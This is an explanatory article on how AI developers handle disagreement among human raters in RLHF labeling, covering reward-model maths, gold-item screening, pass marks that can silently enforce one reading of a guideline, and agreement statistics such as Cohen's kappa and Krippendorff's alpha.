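# Handling Disagreement Among Raters Under Detailed Labeling Guidelines

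## How guidelines, raters and labels fit together

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. A rater reads an output and gives it a label, for example harmful or harmless, or better or worse than another output. The developer's written instructions, called guidelines, describe which label an output should get. Raters who work from the same guidelines still often disagree, sometimes about the output and sometimes about what the guidelines require. The developer trains models on these labels, so it has to turn the disagreement into something a model can learn from, and most ways of doing so favour one interpretation of the guidelines over another.

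In an invented example, a guideline forbids responses that "encourage dangerous dieting". A user asks how long a person can go without food, and the model's response states how many days a healthy adult can fast, without recommending fasting or warning against it. Here and below, a reading is one interpretation of a clause that settles cases its wording leaves open. On the strict reading, giving any such figure counts as encouragement, because someone bent on starving can take it as a target. On the lenient reading, only urging counts, so stating the fact is allowed. Of 100 raters with no training in the guideline, 60 read the clause strictly and mark a violation. The other 40 read it leniently and let the response pass.

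None of the 100 raters made a slip, meaning a label the rater would correct on a second, careful look. The split also doesn't show what the raters themselves think about fasting. A rater may find the figure harmless, even useful, and still mark a violation because that seems to be what the company meant.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase it. Ordinarily a designer writes the rule that computes the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for "a good answer to a question about fasting". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the objective from people's judgments (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Coyne (2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*) still describes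 RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human goals using people's preferences.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a reworked version of its model GPT-3, is a well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Raters first wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 further prompts, and each ranking yielded between six pairwise comparisons (for four outputs) and 36 (for nine). The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

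The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is about 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

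During training, researchers know which response the rater preferred, and they adjust the reward model so that the formula gives that choice a higher probability. They minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. This loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher and close to zero when it scores the preferred one much higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested whether the resulting probabilities match raters' choices. They matched very well for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

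In the third step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT practised on about 31,000 prompts in this way with no human labels at all, so whatever the raters' labels had taught the reward model now governed responses that no rater had seen. To keep the language model from chasing errors in the scores, the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had started with. Leaving out an extra term that some versions used, the training maximises the average of

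r(A) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives response A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

In the fasting example, let A be the response with the figure and B an otherwise similar response without it. Suppose strict readers always prefer B, lenient readers always prefer A, and a randomly chosen rater judges each such pair. B then wins 60% of the time, and the formula gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, the best policy under the penalty makes B more likely than A by a factor of 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split and leave the figure out 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the model would leave the figure out about 98% of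 the time. These numbers are idealised, since real training stops short of the optimum, but in general a weak penalty turns a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Here the model would almost always follow the strict reading, though no one at the company chose it.

The formula also doesn't represent why raters split. A hundred raters who would each pick B six times in ten produce the same score gap as 60 who are sure of one reading and 40 who are sure of the other. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Coyne notes that almost all of the analysis of raters' role also applies to these methods.

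### The people and the order of work

At a large developer, policy specialists, lawyers and product staff may write the guidelines. For InstructGPT, the researchers who ran the training also wrote them. Most raters are not employees. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test, while Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. As intermediaries between guideline writers and raters, researchers answer raters' questions, check the labels and decide what goes into the reward model.

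A complete project runs roughly as follows. The authors draft the guideline and set the labels of some gold items in advance, which they use to train, test or exclude raters. The raters then label the real items, at least some of which go to several raters, and the researchers measure how often the raters agree. Where agreement is poor, someone looks for the cause. Disputed items go to adjudication, where either the raters agree on a label through discussion or a person with authority over the guideline decides it. The authors may also rewrite the clause that caused the dispute. If an item still has more than one label, aggregation reduces them to one by a fixed rule such as majority vote. The final label is then used for training.

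Few projects carry out every step on every item. To limit costs, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. With one label per item, a project has no disagreement to measure or adjudicate and no labels to aggregate. In the fasting example, the final label would depend on which rater got the item, and nobody would notice that the clause has two readings. Ouyang and colleagues list single labeling among the limitations of their work and suggest that repeated labels could reveal where one model is unlikely to suit all raters.

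### Prescriptive and descriptive labeling

Whether the 60/40 split is a fault depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labeling. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply one belief set out in the guideline and put their own view aside. In descriptive labeling, they report their own view, as in a survey. Prescriptive labels suit an engineer at a social media company who needs software that enforces the company's content policy, while descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate speech differ. Descriptive surveys have found, for instance, that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic.

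Under prescriptive labeling, disagreement means that some raters have misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is unclear or incomplete, and either problem needs fixing. The fasting split would be a defect in the clause, and the remedy would be to choose a reading and write it down. Under descriptive labeling, the same split could be the finding itself, provided that the question had asked for the raters' own views. But with no specified correct label to check against, a researcher cannot easily tell a real difference of belief from a rater's error. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement statistics can then show at best how subjective a task is, not how good the labels are. Majority vote also makes no sense for a survey, because it discards the minority answers that the survey was meant to collect.

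A survey of raters' beliefs has to represent some group of people, which may take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 raters and could cover only 15 examples. Prescriptive labeling needs guideline writers who know the subject and the data, and they must decide whose belief the guideline will state. If they leave marginalised people out of that decision, the data may exclude those people's views. But because the belief is written down, others can inspect and dispute it. No guideline is complete, and raters have only their own judgment to go on in cases it doesn't cover. In a small experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given a short definition of hate speech behaved much like raters asked for their personal opinion.

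Röttger and colleagues warn most firmly against collecting labels without deciding between the two purposes, which they call "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use". In the fasting example, the untrained raters' labels cannot serve as a survey, because some of the 100 gave their own opinion and others guessed at the company's. The labels cannot serve as a policy either, because they mix two policies. Coyne describes a similar problem in RLHF and calls it fragmentation. If the instructions do not say whether to follow the company's view, the community's or the rater's own, the reward model learns from a mix of all three. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why agreement among raters in the field is so often low.

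### Two approaches from 2022

InstructGPT leaned towards prescriptive labeling. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were fitting the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions during the project. At one stage raters had to mark whether outputs were "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so the researchers replaced the label with narrower questions, such as whether an output gives harmful advice.

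The detailed instructions for the final evaluations told raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each quality. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness ranked above helpfulness, whereas raters had put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. Raters could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

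That last rule is in effect a descriptive question inside a prescriptive document. A rater judging the fasting response would read that harmless outputs avoid "bad real-world advice" and that medical advice is high-stakes, but would find nothing that settles whether a bare figure counts as advice, and so would have to rely on personal preference. The detail in the guidelines reduced competing readings but did not eliminate them.

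Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues let their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely by their own intuitions. For helpfulness, a rater chatted with the model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, the rater tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers gave some direction, chiefly that "lying isn't helpful". They spot-checked the raters' writing rather than filtering raters by agreement, because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of responses.

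The researchers argued that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, and a long guideline would have meant writing them down. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But the crowd was small, with about 20 people accounting for some 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their most prolific workers.

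The researchers later compared their own labels with the raters' on about 320 items and found only about 63% agreement, which they called poor compared with similar projects. OpenAI's raters agreed about 73% of the time, but that figure is for agreement among raters, not between raters and researchers, and it comes from different material. The ten-point gap therefore does not measure the effect of the detailed instructions.

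On the evidence that Bai and colleagues give, the loose approach did not fail. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it had learned from raters like these. On a separate set of comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the better response 86% of the time, while another group had reported a mean human score of 75%. A plausible explanation is that individual raters make different errors, which partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. These results suggest that labels can be useful without a single stated belief behind them, at least where most people would agree on reflection. They are less reassuring for the fasting clause, because if the 60 strict readers are wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction. More labels from the same kind of rater would only measure the 60%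 more exactly.

### What developers have disclosed since

Both papers are now too old to be a guide to current practice at either company. Later disclosures deal more with the behaviour developers want than with how raters learn to recognise it. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI presented a public document on how its models should behave and said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF. In the spec's first draft, OpenAI (2024) added that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from earlier RLHF documentation.

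By March 2026 the emphasis had moved, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a text written mainly for human readers, including employees, users and policymakers, with contributions from dozens of staff. It lists ambiguities "where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the reasons for revision, and the fasting clause is ambiguous in this way. Short worked examples help fix the intended reading. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that goes straight to the plan complies, while one that first demands an ethical justification does not. OpenAI also says the Model Spec omits parts of the company's training process and some internal policy distinctions.

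Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, has a language model, rather than a human rater, apply written principles to outputs. Coyne observes that such principles are specific enough to reflect some of the designers' own preferences, while an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" reflects almost none.

Disclosure across the industry has not grown steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on what they make public, including the instructions given to data workers. The average total fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The index changed its indicators and added companies in between, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but most of the companies scored in both years went down, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Contracts with data providers also often restrict the sharing of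 preference data, according to a newsletter commentary, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. An outsider may therefore be able to read a developer's equivalent of the fasting clause but have no way to learn whether its raters apply it strictly or leniently.

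## Choosing and training raters with gold items

Before relying on a rater's labels, a project usually tests the rater on gold items, which already have trusted labels. Candidates first take an entry test of these items. Those who pass practise on further items with feedback, and once they start live work, the project hides more gold items among the real ones. Raters who score below a pass mark must retrain or lose the work. These checks are meant to keep out people who click at random, skim the text or have misunderstood the task.

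However, a wrong answer on a gold item can come from a rater's mistake or from a different but plausible reading of the guideline, and the score sheet records an error either way. A response that urges a teenager to stop eating for two weeks violates the dieting clause on either reading, so a rater who lets it pass has made a careless mistake or has not understood the clause. The response that only states how long a healthy adult can fast is a contested item, meaning one on which plausible readings of the guideline give different labels. A careful rater can get it wrong by holding the reading that the project's owners did not choose.

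### Who fixes the gold labels

In an early OpenAI project, the raters themselves produced most of the gold labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. The researchers supplied short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and used the items on which several of them agreed as gold items. It mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's performance and dropped those who did badly.

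As a safeguard, this method keeps an item out of the gold set if the trusted raters split on it, but whether they split depends on who they are. Suppose Scale had drawn three trusted raters at random from the 100 raters in the fasting example. There is about a 27% chance that all three would read the clause the same way. The fasting items would then enter the gold set labeled according to that reading, which would be the strict one in roughly three cases out of four. Every freelancer would have to follow that reading from then on, although nobody had decided which one to use.

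Ziegler and colleagues checked the quality of the labels afterwards. Five raters had independently answered some of the queries, and two researchers also labeled 100 of these. The table shows how often two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
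| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but the appendix shows that these are the figures for raters among themselves.)

For the continuations, raters agreed with researchers somewhat more often than with each other, as one would expect if raters applied the researchers' standard less carefully. For the summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. This evidence is weak because the figures involving researchers have a margin of about five points either way, but the behaviour of the trained models supports the same interpretation. The summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written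 ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

The researchers concluded that the raters had been judging a different kind of quality from the one the model was meant to learn. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, and a rater who mainly checks for copying can work fast. Preferring a copied summary is a possible reading of instructions focused on accuracy, so this was not plain carelessness. Gold items could not have exposed the problem if the trusted raters took the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues put part of the blame on using labels for training almost as soon as they arrived, because a poor rater's work could already be in the reward model by the time anyone noticed.

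### Practice with feedback

In OpenAI's next summarization project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers used their own judgments as the standard for training and choosing raters. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

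Feedback of this kind corrects slips. A rater who overlooked an invented detail in a summary sees it pointed out and looks more carefully next time. Feedback also teaches raters how the researchers interpret the instructions, as was intended in this project. The instructions listed qualities such as accuracy and brevity in rough order of importance, stated that there were no firm rules for trading one against another, and described the skill as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Raters therefore learned part of the standard from the researchers' answers, and an outsider could not have reconstructed that part from the instructions alone.

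The training seems to have brought raters' judgments close to the researchers'. On one subset of two-way comparisons, where random choice would give 50% agreement, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so it is safe to conclude only that a trained rater predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

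The researchers' own labels show more clearly how much discussion alone can raise agreement. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The same careful people did all of this labeling. Discussion may have uncovered some slips, but a rise this large more likely means that the researchers settled on common answers to questions the instructions left open.

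During live work, between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and show them where they differed. The researchers also labeled some items themselves from time to time to track how far each rater agreed with them. Most batches included a further check that needed no gold labels and no ruling on which reading was right. Raters compared human-written summaries with summaries from one of the project's early models, and the researchers tracked how often they preferred one source to the other. A change in that rate would have meant that raters' criteria were drifting, but it stayed roughly constant.

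The project dismissed its lowest-performing raters, but leaving out the labels of workers with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model. This suggests that, among raters who have shown basic competence, disagreement with the researchers is weak evidence that a rater's labels are worthless. The result doesn't show that entry tests are useless, because these workers had all passed the initial threshold.

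### The entry test for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI did more of its rater selection at the start. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors from a larger pool using four criteria.

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, which meant anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers had labeled the same material and measured how far each candidate agreed with them.
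- Candidates ranked several model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cut-offs of about 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 on the written responses. They made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised data.

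The flagging and ranking tests measure both how carefully candidates read and where they draw the line on sensitive content. A candidate who misses a slur in the middle of a long output has made a mistake. A candidate who does not count a mild political joke as sensitive may have read every word and applied a different standard. Both lose the same mark for disagreeing with the researchers, so the tests narrowed the range of judgments among the raters hired. The question about cultural groups was meant to widen the range of their knowledge. OpenAI wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive content across many areas, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

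Once hired, the screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, the held-out raters, who did not take the screening test and whose labels were never used for training. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, at least as often as the screened raters and apparently somewhat more often.

It is fairly safe to conclude that the agreement among the 40 contractors is no evidence that the screening worked, since raters from the same vendors reached a similar level without it. It is harder to say why the held-out group had the higher rate. The two rates may rest on different comparisons, and in the earlier summarization project agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the raters and on how close the two summaries were in quality. The screening also concentrated on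 sensitive content, which appeared in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so an effect there would hardly change the overall figure. Raters who skipped the screening test also still needed instructions to do the job, so we can't assume they were untrained.

Screening may have changed the labels without changing how often raters within each group agreed. If the screened raters had all been strict about fasting and the held-out raters all lenient, each group would have agreed perfectly on the fasting items, but the two groups would have given opposite labels.

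Ouyang and colleagues offer some evidence that the screened and held-out raters were alike. Held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. In another test, the researchers divided their training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. This small loss suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to all five groups. But all five groups had been screened, so the test cannot detect a reading of the guidelines that the screening had already removed. The broad preference for InstructGPT is also weak evidence that the raters read the guidelines alike, because a model that is better on most prompts will win however raters read one clause.

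### How a pass mark removes a reading

The effect can be strong. Suppose an entry test has 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16. Five of the items depend on the fasting clause, and the project's owners have labeled these according to the strict reading. The 100 raters from the earlier example take the test, 60 of them strict readers and 40 lenient.

A rater who consistently reads the clause leniently gets all five fasting items wrong, and so scores at most 15 and fails even with every other item right. A strict rater gets those five right and needs only 11 of the other 15 to pass. If strict raters have an independent 5% chance of error on each of those 15 items, about six in 10,000 fail.

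The test is much worse at catching carelessness. A strict rater who gets 20% of the other items wrong still passes about 84% of the time, while a lenient rater always fails, even with no errors on those items.

Before the test, two raters drawn at random agree on a fasting item with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

Here 0.36 is the chance that both raters are strict and 0.16 the chance that both are lenient. After the test only strict raters are left, so the probability of agreement is 1. If the owners had given the five items the lenient label, the 60 strict raters would have failed and the lenient ones would have passed, and agreement would again be 1 even though the policy was the opposite. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa don't help, since they too depend only on the remaining raters' labels.

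The rise also shows up in the overall statistics. Suppose the live work has the same mix of items as the test, every label is either "violation" or "no violation", and each rater mislabels 5% of the items outside the fasting clause. Raw agreement over all items is then about 81% before the test and about 93% after it. A manager could mistakenly conclude that the raters have become more careful.

The change is larger still for the reward model. With the original split, the response without the figure scored about 0.41 points higher than the response with it. After the test, raters prefer the response without the figure in every such comparison, so the labels no longer limit the gap between the scores or show that four in ten of the original raters would have chosen differently.

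Every lenient rater fails if the test has more contested items than the pass mark allows errors, which here means five contested items and four allowed errors. With fewer contested items, many more of them pass. If lenient raters also get 5% of the uncontested items wrong, 99% of them pass a 20-item test with one fasting item, 79% pass with three and 44% with four. A test author who follows the seemingly good practice of covering the difficult clauses will tend to include more contested items, and so exclude more lenient raters without intending to.

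Published pass marks are in the range where this matters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta required candidates to agree with its criteria on 80% of a 42-question test and to match its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. The second mark allows four misses, so if the answer key had followed one reading on five contested questions, anyone who consistently held the other would have failed. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of language models in Russian, set a lower mark, a match of 0.7 with reference answers. On the invented test, a mark of 80% requires 16 correct answers, which no lenient rater reaches. At InstructGPT's 75%, a lenient rater passes only by getting all 15 other items right, which happens 46% of the time. At 70%, the chance of passing is 83%.

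It is hard to tell how developers set these marks today. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Most developers explained what form the labeling took but gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not disclosing how the companies collect human feedback. His survey covers models released up to August 2025, and companies may have published more since.

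### Retraining or removal

A project can remove a lenient rater who fails the test, or retrain them and let them try again. Either way, everyone who remains labels the fasting items strictly, but the choice affects how the team applies the rest of the guideline. A retrained rater has learned one rule and still uses their own judgment on clauses the test did not cover. If the project removes the rater, it loses that judgment. If people who read one clause leniently also tend to read others that way, dismissing them over five fasting items would make the team stricter on questions that no guideline author has considered.

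Retraining also makes labels less informative about what raters think, because a person who needs the work will learn to give the answer that passes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem when they list, among the influences on their raters' preferences, that the raters received the instructions as part of a paid job. Losing information about raters' opinions is acceptable, even desirable, in a prescriptive project, but a descriptive project that retrained raters until they matched a gold label would falsify the opinions it was meant to record.

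### The case for enforcing one reading

There is a strong case for using gold items to enforce one reading of a guideline. A developer that forbids encouragement of dangerous dieting has to apply the rule consistently, or users who ask nearly the same question may get different treatment. Once the developer has decided that bare figures count as encouragement, a rater who keeps passing them is applying a different rule. It is reasonable to retrain that rater, and to remove them if retraining fails.

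But the argument holds only if someone with authority over the guideline has made the decision and written it into the clause. Otherwise the rule exists only in the answer key, so raters learn it by getting gold items wrong, and people outside the project have no way to learn it.

Researchers' own labels are a weak substitute for such a decision. In the summarization project, two researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If one of them had written the key, the other would on average have fallen just short of the 75% agreement that OpenAI later looked for in InstructGPT candidates. The tasks were different, so this is only an illustration of how candidates could be hired or rejected based on one person's unexamined judgment.

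### Scoring contested items separately

The simplest remedy is to leave contested items out of the pass mark. The project's owners and a few careful raters can first label the candidate gold items independently. An item is contested if they disagree and each side can cite words in the guideline. In the example, this leaves 15 items to score, all outside the fasting clause. The shorter test is fairer to lenient readers and better at catching carelessness. With a pass mark of 13 out of 15, raters who slip on 5% of items pass about 96% of the time, however they read the clause, and raters who slip on 20% pass only about 40% of the time.

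The five fasting items can stay on the test but be scored separately. A strict rater who gets four of them right has probably made one mistake. A rater who gets none right is almost certainly following the other reading, since someone choosing at random between two labels would miss all five only about 3% of the time. If the developer has decided how to read the clause, a supervisor can explain the decision and retest that rater on new fasting items. If not, the result is a reason to examine the clause before blaming the rater.

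Some recent projects do part of this. In *Eye of Judgement*, when a candidate's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor with expertise in the subject read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was. The supervisor can then recognise a reasoned disagreement, though the decision is still the supervisor's.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments on whether AI agents leak sensitive information, gives raters guidelines and one practice example before they start. Its labeling page requires a written reason of a minimum length and warns raters when their answers contradict each other. After a rater submits a first set of labels, the page shows an AI-generated list of the information in each response, with no judgment of whether sharing it was appropriate. These measures are all meant to catch careless mistakes, and they leave the rater to decide what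 counts as sensitive. If there is no clear majority, the researchers collect more labels.

The drawback of separate scoring is that hiring careful raters of both kinds carries their disagreement into the live labels. Two raters drawn at random from the original 100 will still agree on only 52% of the fasting items. Someone still has to decide what the clause means, and until then the project will keep paying for fasting labels that it may have to redo.

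## Measuring agreement and reading the number

Careful raters will still give conflicting labels, so a project needs to measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that match. If two raters mark an output unsafe and a third marks it safe, one of the three possible pairs matches, so raw agreement on that output is one third.

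Raw agreement is hard to compare between projects because raters agree on some items by chance. Two people choosing at random between two labels match half the time, and with three labels, a third of the time. Chance matches are more common when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a collection in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of the items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

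### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the usual correction for two raters:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Kappa is (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is the raw agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Aₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which the first rater gave the label times the share to which the second rater gave it. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

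In each of two hypothetical cases, two raters label 100 outputs as safe or unsafe and disagree on 20, ten in each direction.

| | Balanced case | Rare-label case |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark unsafe | 40 | 2 |
| Both mark safe | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first rater marks unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater marks unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.789 |
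| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the balanced case, each rater marks half the outputs unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. In the rare-label case, each rater marks only 12 outputs unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789 and kappa is 0.011/0.211, or about 0.05. The raters still agree on 80% of outputs, but that is barely better than chance.

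### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item. For item i, the share of matching pairs is

Aᵢ = Σ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1))

where nᵢₖ is the number of raters who gave the item label k, c is the number of raters per item, and the sum runs over the labels. Aₒ is the average of Aᵢ over all items. Chance agreement comes from the pooled labels: if Pₖ is the share of all ratings that used label k, then Aₑ = Σ Pₖ². The final fraction is the same as Cohen's.

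Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient that also pools the raters' labels. Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's label frequencies separate, which matters when raters read the guidelines differently. Suppose a batch contains only fasting items, and a strict rater marks every item a violation while a lenient rater marks none. They never agree, but Cohen's chance term is also 0, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Scott's chance term is 0.5, which makes pi −1.

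Most batches are less extreme. If all 20 disagreements in the balanced case ran in the same direction, kappa would be 0.62 and pi 0.60. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled form, pi, for testing whether other raters would reproduce the labels, and they show that the difference between kappa and pi shrinks as the number of raters grows.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

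Dₒ is the observed disagreement within items, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had distributed the same labels over the items. With two raters, two labels and nothing missing, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁)

where n is the total number of labels (twice the number of items), d is the number of items on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of times they used each label. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small example in which two observers agree on six items out of ten. Alpha is only 0.095. For the balanced and rare-label cases it is 0.60 and 0.06, close to Cohen's kappa.

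Alpha also works when items have different numbers of labels, which is common in live projects. It compares labels within each item, so an item with a single label drops out. For ordered scales, the formula weights each disagreement by a squared distance, so "harmless" against "severely harmful" counts for more than "harmless" against "slightly harmful". The choice of distance changes the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same labels give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

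*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews more than a dozen agreement measures and matches them to types of data. Only a few of them suit the designs most common in labeling model outputs.

| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, every item, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi |
| Several raters, equal number of labels per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing labels or varying numbers of raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
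| Ordered scale | Weighted kappa for two raters, otherwise alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Preference pairs without ties | Raw agreement, or kappa with chance agreement near 0.5 |
| Preference pairs with ties or degrees of preference | Alpha with an ordinal distance |

Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha for two raters and unordered labels is nearly equal to Scott's pi. James describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but it comes close to kappa only when one rater uses each label about as often as the other. James warns against using correlation to measure agreement on numerical scores. If one rater always scores two points higher than the other, the correlation is perfect although they never give the same score.

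If the labeling page shuffles the order of the two responses in a preference pair, raters will pick "left" and "right" about equally often. Kappa is then 2Aₒ − 1, which rescales the observed agreement Aₒ without adding information about the raters. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the held-out raters' 77.3% to about 0.55.

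### Rare labels

In much safety labeling most outputs are acceptable, so the rare-label case is closer to ordinary work than the balanced one. Artstein and Poesio give a formula that explains why kappa falls so far. When both raters use the rare label equally often,

κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

where δ is the share of items that both raters mark unsafe and ε is the share that only one particular rater marks unsafe. The first fraction is the proportion of one rater's unsafe items that the other rater also marked unsafe. Here it is 2 out of 12, or 0.167. The second fraction is 0.114, which leaves 0.053. The 78 items that both raters marked safe hardly help, because raters who mark nearly everything safe will agree on most of those anyway.

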